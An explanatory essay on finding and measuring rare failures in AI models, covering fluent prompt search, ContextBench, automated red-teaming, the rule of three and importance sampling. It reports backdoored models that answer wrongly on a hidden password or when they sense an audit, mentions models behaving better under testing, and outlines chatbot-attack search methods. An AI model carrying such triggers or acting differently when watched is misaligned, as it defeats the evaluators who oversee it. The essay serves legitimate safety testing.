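A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Plain gradient ascent can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move a small step from "parcel" towards "refund", because there is no token there. The model converts each token into a list of numbers that a program can adjust, but the adjusted list usually matches no token, and replacing it with the nearest real one can lose much of the activation. Researchers have therefore adapted automated methods for attacking chatbots, which try many changes of wording and keep those that raise the score.

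Without a constraint, these searches tend to return gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for text that a language model finds hard to predict. Their measure is *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p over the tokens of the prompt, where p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. The search maximises

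s(x) − λ · cross-entropy(x).

The penalty keeps prompts realistic, as the realism term does for images. In 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, the average cross-entropy was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A cross-entropy of 3.7 corresponds to a *perplexity* of about 40, which means that the next token is about as hard to guess as a choice among 40 equally likely ones. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 (a perplexity below about 400) as reasonably similar to the passages.

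The best value of λ differs between targets, so the program tries eight values at once and returns a range of prompts from readable to extreme. One search targeted the lead of "dog" over every other possible next token in Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your" had a perplexity of 94 and gave "dog" a small lead. A string containing the word "canine" and fragments of code had a perplexity of 18,840 and gave "dog" a lead four times as large.

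One unit in Pythia's tenth layer responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.". The search found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it, and that two such phrases side by side activate it even more strongly. Finding either in ordinary text would mean scanning a very large amount of it. But across 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could easily have missed the strongest prompts.

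For that unit, at a cross-entropy of 4, the search produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of real text. The search did less well in a broader test, which used random directions in Pythia's internal activations and compared the search with a scan of 100 million tokens. The search clearly won when it could return any text, but did slightly worse than the real passages when restricted to a cross-entropy below 6. Its advantage in that test therefore came from prompts that don't resemble ordinary text.

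### Scores for activation and fluency

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 205 internal features of two small language models. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's activations into many parts that each tend to have one meaning. The researchers counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range chosen to match human-written text. Human ratings of fluency on a sample agreed closely with cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94).

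They tested the search by Thompson and colleagues and two extensions of it. In one, the language model GPT-4o periodically rewrites the candidate prompts. In the other, a second model fills in new text around the words that contribute most to the activation. The table gives the share of features on which each method reached a higher activation than the method or passages named at the top of the column, within the fluency range.

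| Method | GPT-4o writing prompts alone | Best passages from real text | Original fluent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fluent search | 97.3% | 95.1% | – |
| With GPT-4o rewriting | 98.7% | 94.9% | 57.0% |
| With a second model filling in | 98.6% | 96.9% | 60.0% |
| Search without a fluency penalty | 82.1% | 68.8% | 6.3% |

The fluent searches did much better against real passages here than in the restricted test on Pythia. One possible reason is the looser cross-entropy limit of 9, which allows a perplexity of about 8,100, roughly twenty times what the limit of 6 allows. The comparison is rough because the models and targets also differed.

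*ContextBench* also includes 500 short stories in which a program edits one sentence to make a chosen word likely to come next. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the word was "rash", meaning hasty. The program produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". This made "rash" more likely by evoking its medical meaning, but the sentence would be useless to someone who wanted a plausible story about a hasty politician.

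The hardest tasks used models with a hidden trigger. Three of these models answered science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password of one, two or three tokens. The fluent search recovered the one-token password in 5.1 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent without the fluency penalty, and neither search recovered a longer one. Graham and colleagues explain that the score doesn't rise until the whole password is present, so it can't guide a search that changes one token at a time towards the password.

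The search also failed on another model, which answered wrongly when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. The researchers then trained a simple detector for the trigger on the model's internal activations and used the detector's output as the target score. With this target, the search elicited the wrong answers almost every time. But they needed examples of the trigger to train the detector, which a tester looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

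*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reports a newer search method, tested on 486 features of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. The method reached a higher activation than each of three earlier methods on 70 to 84 per cent of the features. These figures compare only activation and do not take into account whether the prompts were readable.

They also questioned whether a fluency penalty helps. On 50 mostly difficult features, adding the penalty to a simpler search lowered the activations, and heavier penalties lowered them further. Three raters, one of them an author, then judged how clearly the prompts showed what each feature responds to. The penalty made no significant difference to clarity, and prompts with very high activations were usually clear even without it.

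That is a good reason to drop the penalty when interpreting a feature. A stress-tester, however, wants the penalty as a rough stand-in for p(x). It is rough because a well-written sonnet, for example, may have a low cross-entropy, but hardly any customer would send one to a shop's help desk.

### Sampling prompts that produce a behaviour

Fixed-unit sampling also works for language models, with a behaviour, such as revealing a phone number, in place of the unit. The tester wants to sample prompts x from p(x | behaviour). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(x) · f(x), where f(x) is now the probability that prompt x produces the behaviour.

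The simplest way to get such prompts is to have a language model write many of them, send each to the tested model once, and keep those that produce the behaviour. Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot this way in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their model wrote half a million questions, most of which read like ordinary English, and 3.7 per cent drew offensive replies. If the writing model's prompts follow the usage distribution, the prompts kept are exact samples from p(x | behaviour). However, the method finds rare failures slowly, as any plain sampling does.

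Perez and colleagues also rewarded the writing model for questions that drew offensive replies. The share that did so rose above 40 per cent, but the reward pushed the model to maximise its score at the expense of variety, and most of its questions mentioned being invisible.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li and colleagues trained an "investigator" model to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in a target model. The investigator first learns to predict which prompt led to a given reply, then receives rewards for prompts that make the wanted reply more likely. A further stage of training steers it away from strategies it has already used. It succeeded on every item in a selection of harmful requests, and 85 per cent of the time when trying to make the target model state a falsehood. Its prompts were readable and used a variety of strategies.

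*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the probability of each token as the text is written. Suppose a model writing a customer's message has reached "Where is my", and the next token is "parcel" with probability 0.9 or "mother's" with probability 0.001. Suppose also that messages continuing with "parcel" lead to a leak once in 10,000 times, and those continuing with "mother's" once in 20. To sample messages that lead to leaks, the program multiplies each token's probability by the chance of a leak after it, which gives 0.00009 for "parcel" and 0.00005 for "mother's". If these are the only two options, the share of "mother's" rises from about 1 in 900 to more than 1 in 3.

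Nobody knows these chances in advance, so the method trains a *twist function* to estimate them from unfinished text. It also generates many texts in parallel, dropping the unpromising ones and copying the promising ones, with weights that correct for errors in the estimates. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues used the method to sample a model's own undesirable outputs. A tester could also apply it to a model that writes the customer's side of a conversation.

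### When the generator is a separate model

The deep belief network studied in 2009 also generated the images, so if fixing a unit never produced a seven with a bar through it, the researchers learned something about the network they were studying. DGN-AM uses separate networks for these two roles, as does any tester who uses one model to write prompts for another. The test may then miss inputs that would make the tested model fail, because the generator can't produce them.

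DGN-AM produced poor images of the faces of people and animals. Its images were best for CaffeNet, the network used to train its generator, and worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which have different designs. Nguyen and colleagues note that those two networks are also deeper, which may have weakened the gradient, so the generator may not be the only cause. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* did poorly with captions about people or giraffes, neither of which was a category in its generator's training set.

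A generator can also add features of its own. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that with a powerful generator it may be unclear whether a feature of an image comes from the generator or from the tested network. They had some evidence that DGN-AM's generator was flexible. When they trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the synthetic images had swapped colours too, although the generator had learned from normal photographs.

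A language model can partly fill both roles, because it assigns probabilities to text as well as responding to it. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B as both the model under test and the judge of fluency. They also found that using larger judges led to prompts that were easier for people to understand, which is a reason to use a separate judge.

Whether the online shop finds a failure can depend on which generator it uses. Suppose its assistant leaks addresses only when customers write in Welsh, and the generator was trained on English messages. The generator may write a million prompts without producing one in Welsh, and the shop will find no leaks. Rewarding the generator for high scores won't help much, because it never produces a Welsh message to be rewarded. The shop would have to add Welsh messages to the generator's training data or write some by hand.

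## What a run of realistic inputs without a failure proves

Suppose the shop stops relying on generators and checks 5,000 real conversations, including the Welsh ones, and finds no leak. The estimated failure rate is then zero, but the assistant could still leak. An assistant that leaks on average once in 5,000 conversations would pass this test more than a third of the time.

### The rule of three

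Let r be the failure rate, and suppose that the n test conversations are independent draws from the usage distribution. Each one is clean with probability 1 − r, so all n are clean with probability (1 − r)^n. The higher the failure rate, the smaller this probability. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of r at which it has dropped to 5 per cent:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

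The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r when r is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations on more than 30 patients without complications.

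AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174. For the shop's 5,000 conversations, the limit is about 1 in 1,670, so at 200,000 conversations a month the assistant could still be leaking 120 times a month. A million clean conversations bring the limit down to about 1 in 334,000, but a chatbot with a billion conversations a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

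The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate could be far below the limit. *The First Positive* applies the rule to a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 cases. If the false-positive rate is at its upper limit, only 1.7 per cent of positive results are correct, and if it is zero, all of them are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in later calculations as a precaution can backfire. If the shop budgeted for 120 leaks a month, it would be treating a pessimistic limit as a forecast.

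The limit also covers only the failures that the judge can detect. If the judge misses half of all leaks, a clean run limits the rate of detected leaks to 3/n and the rate of all leaks to about 6/n.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 5,000 conversations came from 200 customers with 25 each, and each customer's conversations tend to go well or badly together, they contain less information than 5,000 independent ones. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per customer and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 5,000 conversations count as about 1,470. Kaur applies the same correction to families of similar benchmark prompts, but calls it a rough guide and recommends calculating the limit itself with a statistical model of the groups.

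Sampling several replies to one prompt raises the same problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which Anthropic counted 4 of 328 prompts as having produced a harmful reply. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The result therefore gives a failure rate per prompt (between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence) rather than per reply, although users receive individual replies.

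### Very low failure rates

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how long a safety-critical program must run without failing before anyone could trust it. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. They found that if the observer starts with no particular view, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of running another s hours without one is t/(t + s).

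When s equals t, this is one half. So after 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. Likewise, after a million clean conversations, the chance that the next million will include a failure is about one half. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day handles a million in about a minute and a half.

Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider this requirement excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But an observer would need to see 10⁹ hours without a failure to expect an even chance of another 10⁹, and one machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long. A million copies running in parallel would accumulate those hours in about six weeks, but someone would have to supply realistic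 inputs for all of them and check the results.

Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but they need evidence. A tester who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only a thousand, must in effect have believed in the million hours from the start. Littlewood and Strigini considered what could justify such a belief. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, the chance that the next one will also be reliable enough is only 11 in 12, again for an observer with no prior view. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to justify the confidence required.

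One solution is to design the surrounding system so that it does not need nearly perfect software. British guidelines for nuclear power stations, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. By the rule of three, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure. The shop could do something similar by restricting database lookups to the logged-in customer's records, because the assistant's own failure rate would then matter much less.

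### Deciding between two failure rates

Kaur treats a clean run as evidence for choosing between two hypotheses: that the failure rate is p₁, which is too high, or p₀, which is acceptable. The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable n clean trials are under each:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a smaller ratio lowers them.

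A run of 520 prompts without a failure is 0.77 times as likely if the model's failure rate is 0.001 as it is if the rate is 0.0005. Someone who thought both rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a 44 per cent chance, so they would have learned almost nothing from the test. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the ratio is 0.07, which lowers that chance to about 7 per cent. The result is more informative here because a model that fails 1 per cent of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average.

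Kaur distinguishes two standards that are easy to confuse. The first requires only that a model with failure rate p₁ have less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. The second requires that a clean run reduce the odds of p₁ against p₁/2 by a factor of ten.

| Failure rate p₁ | Clean trials for the first standard | Clean trials for the second standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
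| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |

How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers both rates equally likely and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the evidence must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials at a rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the largest practical benchmark and concludes that for rates below about 1 in 70,000, no clean run of that size can even halve the odds. The 100,000 limit is an assumption about budgets, so a developer that can replay a million stored conversations could halve the odds at rates ten times lower.

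Kaur also says that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and candidate failure rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. But one failure in 520 also counts in the model's favour, because even the lower rate predicts two or three. If the lower rate is kept at half the higher, a clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the higher rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent. Below that range, the single failure is stronger evidence.

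The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. Its algebra is simple enough to check by hand, but its example failure rates are assumptions, because developers have published few measured rates.

### Searches that break every model

The same formula applies to a program that searches for synthetic extreme inputs, but it uses the search's chances of success against an unsafe model and against a safe one instead of failure rates in use. A safe model here is one whose failure rate in use is acceptable, even if an unusual enough input can still make it fail.

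Suppose a search finds a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 1/9. Kaur measures evidence in *bits*, each of which changes the odds by a factor of two, so this result provides 3.17 bits. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.0005 rather than 0.001.

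If the search succeeds against 90 per cent of *both* kinds, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and a failed search provides zero bits about which kind of model was tested. A successful search provides none either. Kaur calls how much a test changes the odds its *discrimination*, and argues that this matters more than the attack success rate that testers usually report. Even if the search succeeds against 90 per cent of one kind and 85 per cent of the other, five failed searches provide only 2.92 bits in total, less than one failed search provides when the rates are 90 and 10 per cent.

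The shop's 40 successes in 50 searches are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. If the same program also succeeds 80 per cent of the time against assistants that hardly ever leak in ordinary use, the result is no evidence that the shop's assistant leaks more often than they do.

To measure discrimination, a tester first needs a model with a known fault to try the search on. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but rarely report how often their tests catch the faults. Estimating how often the search succeeds against an acceptable model is harder, because the tester needs some other reason to call that model acceptable. If the tested model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a failed search is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

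An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. Counting each message as a trial would overstate the evidence from a failed attack a hundredfold.

### Benchmark prompts and ordinary traffic

A run without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the failures come from a kind of input that is very rare in the test but makes up nearly all of the traffic. The test would probably be clean, but the deployed model would fail almost constantly. For the same reason, the shop's million English test messages put no limit on the failure rate for Welsh customers.

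Kaur measured how far two benchmarks, AdvBench and the 400-prompt HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One similarity measure used shared words and word pairs, and the other used a language model's numerical representation of each sentence. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their average similarity to the real messages was 0.057 and 0.055, lower by a factor of 3.1 to 3.5.

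Some gap is unsurprising, since prompts on any narrow subject, such as cooking, will resemble each other more than they resemble general traffic. The measurement confirms that these benchmarks are not samples of ordinary use, but it doesn't show how much higher or lower the failure rate would be on real messages.

It also isn't evidence about deliberate attacks. The real messages were mostly ordinary, and Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from them but close to what attackers send, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The shop might therefore learn something from an AdvBench run without failures about how its model handles attacks, but very little about how it handles parcel enquiries.

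### Measuring reliability and improving it

Testers want to lower a failure rate as well as estimate it, and the best inputs for each purpose may differ. Frankl and colleagues compared operational testing, which uses ordinary inputs, with debug testing, which looks for faults, by calculating the failure rate that remains after testing and repair. They assumed that testers notice every failure and that each repair fixes every input that fails for the same reason, without causing new failures.

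Suppose a program has a single fault, which causes a failure with probability r in ordinary use and d in a debug test. After T tests, the expected remaining failure rate is r(1 − r)^T with operational testing and r(1 − d)^T with debug testing, so debug testing is better if d is greater than r. If debug tests cost more, debug testing is better when d times the number of debug tests the budget allows is greater than r times the number of operational tests it allows. For example, if a fault affects 1 in 5,000 ordinary conversations and 1 in 100 specially written ones, debug testing is better when each special conversation costs 20 times as much to make and check, but not when it costs 100 times as much.

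When a program has several faults, the better testing method can depend on how long the testing lasts. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has one large fault that affects 1 in 1,000 uses and 19 small ones that each affect 1 in 10,000. The debug tester is good at finding the large fault but hardly ever finds the small ones.

| Tests run | Remaining failure rate, operational testing | Remaining failure rate, debug testing |
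|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290% | 0.290% |
| 400 | 0.250% | 0.226% |
| 1,318 | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 10,000 | 0.070% | 0.190% |

Debug testing does better at first because it removes the large fault sooner. After that it finds almost nothing more, while operational testing gradually removes the small faults too.

The opposite can also happen, with debug testing repeatedly finding only faults that hardly matter in use. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". In another of their examples, one fault affects 1 per cent of uses and five others affect 0.1 per cent each, and the aim is to bring the total down to 1 per cent with six tests. A debug tester with a 50 per cent chance of finding each small fault will almost certainly find something. But reaching the target requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones, and the tester's chance of doing so is 4.1 per cent,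 compared with 5.8 per cent for operational testing.

Operational testing finds faults more slowly as the program improves. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The most common faults had appeared early, and each later one took longer to find and made less difference once removed.

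Debug testing therefore works best when the tester has good reason to suspect where the important faults are, and when the budget is small or the faults are too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Operational testing is better when the tester's guesses are poor, or when many small faults are scattered through ordinary use and there is time to find them. The better method can change as faults disappear, so Frankl and colleagues suggest using different methods at different stages. They assume that repairs are perfect, which is doubtful for neural networks. Retraining AlexNet on fooling images, for example, made it mislabel recognisable pictures.

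Debug testing is less suited than testing on realistic inputs to measuring a failure rate, even when it finds no failures. An engineer who sees a bridge hold twice its normal traffic can infer that it will carry normal traffic, because load stresses a bridge in a predictable way. Littlewood and Strigini say that software usually has no comparable measure of stress. An assistant that handles a thousand jumbled messages without failing may still give a customer her mother's address when she asks politely. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing as an aid to debugging rather than a way to measure dependability.

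A tester can still estimate the failure rate from the failures a debug test finds. The tester records how much more likely each input was in the test than in use, then corrects the count with importance weights.

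## Favouring extreme inputs and correcting for it

This correction works only if the tester knows how likely the test was to produce each input. Nobody knows this for the word-changing search used to attack the shop's assistant. The *tilted distribution*, by contrast, starts from the usage distribution p(x) and makes high-scoring inputs more likely by a factor that the tester can calculate.

### The temperature

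The tilted distribution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) over all inputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tester chooses T, a positive number called the *temperature*, and can use it like a dial. If T is very large, exp(s(x)/T) is close to 1 for every input, so q is almost the same as p and the samples are realistic. As T falls towards 0, the highest-scoring input gains on all the others, until nearly every sample is the maximiser among the inputs that p allows.

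An input that never occurs in use has p(x) = 0, so q(x) is also 0 at every temperature. In the earlier example of a unit with weights 3 and 4, gradient ascent ended at (0.6, 0.8), which was not in the data, so tilting the data by the unit's activation can never produce it. If it occurred once in a million inputs, it would become the most common sample once T fell below about 0.15.

The tilted distribution also gives the best possible trade-off between score and realism, if realism is measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

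KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)).

This is the average, over the test inputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each input is in the test than in use. It is zero if q and p are the same, positive if they differ, and infinite if the test includes an input that never occurs in use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state without proof that the tilted distribution maximises

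(average score under q) − T · KL(q‖p).

The proof is short. Write q* for the tilted distribution and q for any other. Taking logarithms in the definition of q* gives s(x) = T · log(q*(x)/p(x)) + T · log Z. After substituting this for the score, p(x) cancels, and the quantity to maximise becomes

T · log Z − T · KL(q‖q*).

The first term is the same for every q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* does better than any other distribution. T is therefore the number of points of score subtracted for each unit of divergence from ordinary use.

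Two of the earlier methods are closely related to tilting. If the score is the logarithm of the failure probability f(x) and T is 1, then q(x) is proportional to p(x) · f(x), which is the distribution that fixed-unit sampling draws from when the unit marks a failure. The fluent search by Thompson and colleagues maximises the score minus λ times the cross-entropy. If the model that judges fluency is used as p, the search looks for the most probable prompt in a tilted distribution whose T is λ divided by the number of tokens. It returns only that prompt, but a tester needs samples from the distribution to estimate a failure rate.

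### From test failures to a failure rate

The failure rate is the sum of p(x) · f(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

failure rate = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q. A tester can therefore draw n inputs from q, run the model on each, add up the importance weights p(x)/q(x) of the inputs that led to failures, and divide by n. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every input that can both occur in use and cause a failure. For the tilted distribution, the weight is Z · exp(−s(x)/T), so failures on higher-scoring inputs count for less.

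Suppose most messages to the shop's assistant are ordinary parcel enquiries, some are awkward, such as a woman asking where her mother's parcel is, and a very few are bizarre jumbles of code. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Message | Share of use | Score | Chance of a leak | Share of tests at T = 1 | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98999 | 0 | 0 | 0.367 | 2.69 |
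| Awkward | 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.551 | 0.018 |
| Bizarre | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.00012 |

The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000105, or about 1 in 9,500. Awkward messages cause 95 per cent of the leaks.

In 10,000 tests at T = 1, the shop should expect about 55 leaks from awkward messages and 409 from bizarre ones. That is a failure rate of 4.6 per cent, more than 400 times the true rate, and bizarre messages cause 88 per cent of the leaks. The weights correct both figures. The 55 leaks from awkward messages count as 1.00 leak and the 409 from bizarre messages as 0.05. The total is 1.05 in 10,000, which is the true rate, and bizarre messages account for about 5 per cent of it.

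If the shop went by the raw counts, it would fix the wrong problem first. Blocking jumbled messages would remove 88 per cent of the leaks in the test but only 5 per cent of those in use. The most common failure in an extreme test may account for few of the failures in use, so a tester should weight the failures before ranking them. The shop might still deal with the jumbled messages first if those leaks did far more damage. It might also do so if it expected such messages to become more common, but it would then have to recalculate the weights for the new p(x).

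A test tilted toward extreme inputs that finds no leaks is weaker evidence about the overall leak rate than an ordinary test of the same size. Only about a third of its n messages are ordinary, so the upper limit on the leak rate is roughly 8/n instead of the usual 3/n.

The weights also require Z, which is a sum over too many possible texts to calculate directly. Wu and Hilton estimate it from the test inputs, because the average of exp(−s(x)/T) over samples from q equals 1/Z. In the example this average is 0.371, so the estimate of Z is 1/0.371, or 2.69. Ordinary messages contribute nearly all of the average, so the estimate works only if the test still includes some.

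### How far to tilt

The next table shows the same three kinds of message at different temperatures. The last column gives the number of tests needed to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 10 per cent, assuming the tester knows Z.

| T | Ordinary | Awkward | Bizarre | Tests that fail | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 952,000 |
| 5 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.007% | 0.03% | 346,000 |
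| 2 | 88.9% | 10.9% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 83,000 |
| 1 | 36.7% | 55.1% | 8.2% | 4.6% | 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 4.3% | 95.6% | 47.9% | 209,000 |
| 0.25 | about 0 | 0.0002% | almost 100% | 50.0% | 4.4 billion |

A moderate tilt greatly reduces the number of tests needed, but a strong tilt requires more tests than no tilt at all. The number needed depends on the variance of each test's contribution to the estimate, which is Σ q(x) · f(x) · w(x)² − r², where w(x) is the importance weight and r is the failure rate. This variance is large when the failures that contribute most to r are rare in the test, because each one then has a large weight. At T = 0.25, a leak from an awkward message has a weight of about 4,850.

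At T = 0.25, only about one test in 485,000 uses an awkward message, so a run of 10,000 will almost certainly contain only bizarre ones. About half of them fail, all with the same tiny weight, and the estimated failure rate is 0.000005. That is 21 times too low, but its calculated standard error is only 1 per cent of the estimate, so the tester may not notice that anything is wrong. If the tester also had to estimate Z from this run, the estimated failure rate would be too high. With only bizarre messages in the run, each would get a weight of 1, and the estimate would be about 50 per cent.

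If each input either always fails or never does, the ideal choice of q is the distribution of failing inputs that occur in use. Every weight then equals the failure rate, so a single test gives the exact answer. But calculating that weight requires already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods can only approximate the ideal.

### Outputs that occur once in a billion inputs

Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tested how well such methods work on real networks. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. A "failure" was a harmless event in which the model picked a particular token as the most likely next one. The score was that token's *logit*, the number the model gives each candidate token before converting these numbers into probabilities.

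The researchers defined eight input distributions, each of which draws every token independently. One produces random English words in proportion to their frequency, another produces hexadecimal characters, and a third puts random capitals and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". To measure how often each model outputs a given token, they ran it on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model per estimate. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually fail to produce the target.

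Two of the four methods use importance sampling. *Independent token gradient importance sampling* (ITGIS) adjusts the token probabilities at each position in the text separately. It draws a batch of inputs, uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit on average, and makes the helpful tokens more likely in the next batch. It does this 256 times and averages the weighted estimates from all the batches. The method can miss combinations of tokens. For instance, if the target appears only when the last two tokens are identical, no single token helps much by itself.

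*Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* (MHIS) tilts whole inputs. It starts from a random input and repeatedly proposes a new token at one position, favouring tokens that are likely to raise the logit, judging by the gradient. It accepts or rejects each proposal by a rule which ensures that, in the long run, it visits each input in proportion to its probability under the tilted distribution. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a program for attacking chatbots. They note that testers can use any attack method in this way if they can calculate the importance weights.

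The other two methods run the model on random inputs and extrapolate from its internal numbers, without searching for an input that produces the target. *Gaussian logit difference* (GLD) records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest one on each input, fits a bell curve to these shortfalls, and uses it to estimate the chance that the shortfall is zero. *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) splits each input's activations just before the output into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. About 65,000 real inputs give 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them in which the target has the highest logit.

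Wu and Hilton scored each estimate r̂ of a true rate r by the loss r/r̂ − ln(r/r̂) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. A tenfold overestimate has a loss of 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Best constant" means giving the same estimate for every token. Plain sampling could do only about as well as this.

| Model | Best constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
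|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

On average, both importance samplers beat both extrapolation methods at every model size. ITGIS was best on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger two, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But results varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS was far better than ITGIS on one distribution (0.55 against 2.30) but worse on random Spanish text (2.19 against 1.66).

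The best temperature also varied, from 0.3 to 5 depending on the method, model and distribution. Wu and Hilton chose it by trying nine values on 100 tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which are much easier to measure. A tester could likewise tune the temperature on fairly common failures before looking for rare ones. This assumes that rare failures respond similarly to the score.

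Importance sampling still fails if the search can't find an example. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But treating the bits as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2^256. The password triggers in *ContextBench* caused a milder version of this problem, since the score didn't indicate whether the search was getting closer.

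Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation, although importance sampling gave more accurate estimates. They also want methods that could help make a failure rarer, by training the model to reduce the failure's estimated probability. With an importance sampler, that amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Extrapolation might offer something new, but the extrapolation method Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) needs improvement first. Giving it many more samples helped only up to a point, because it assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, which is not really true.

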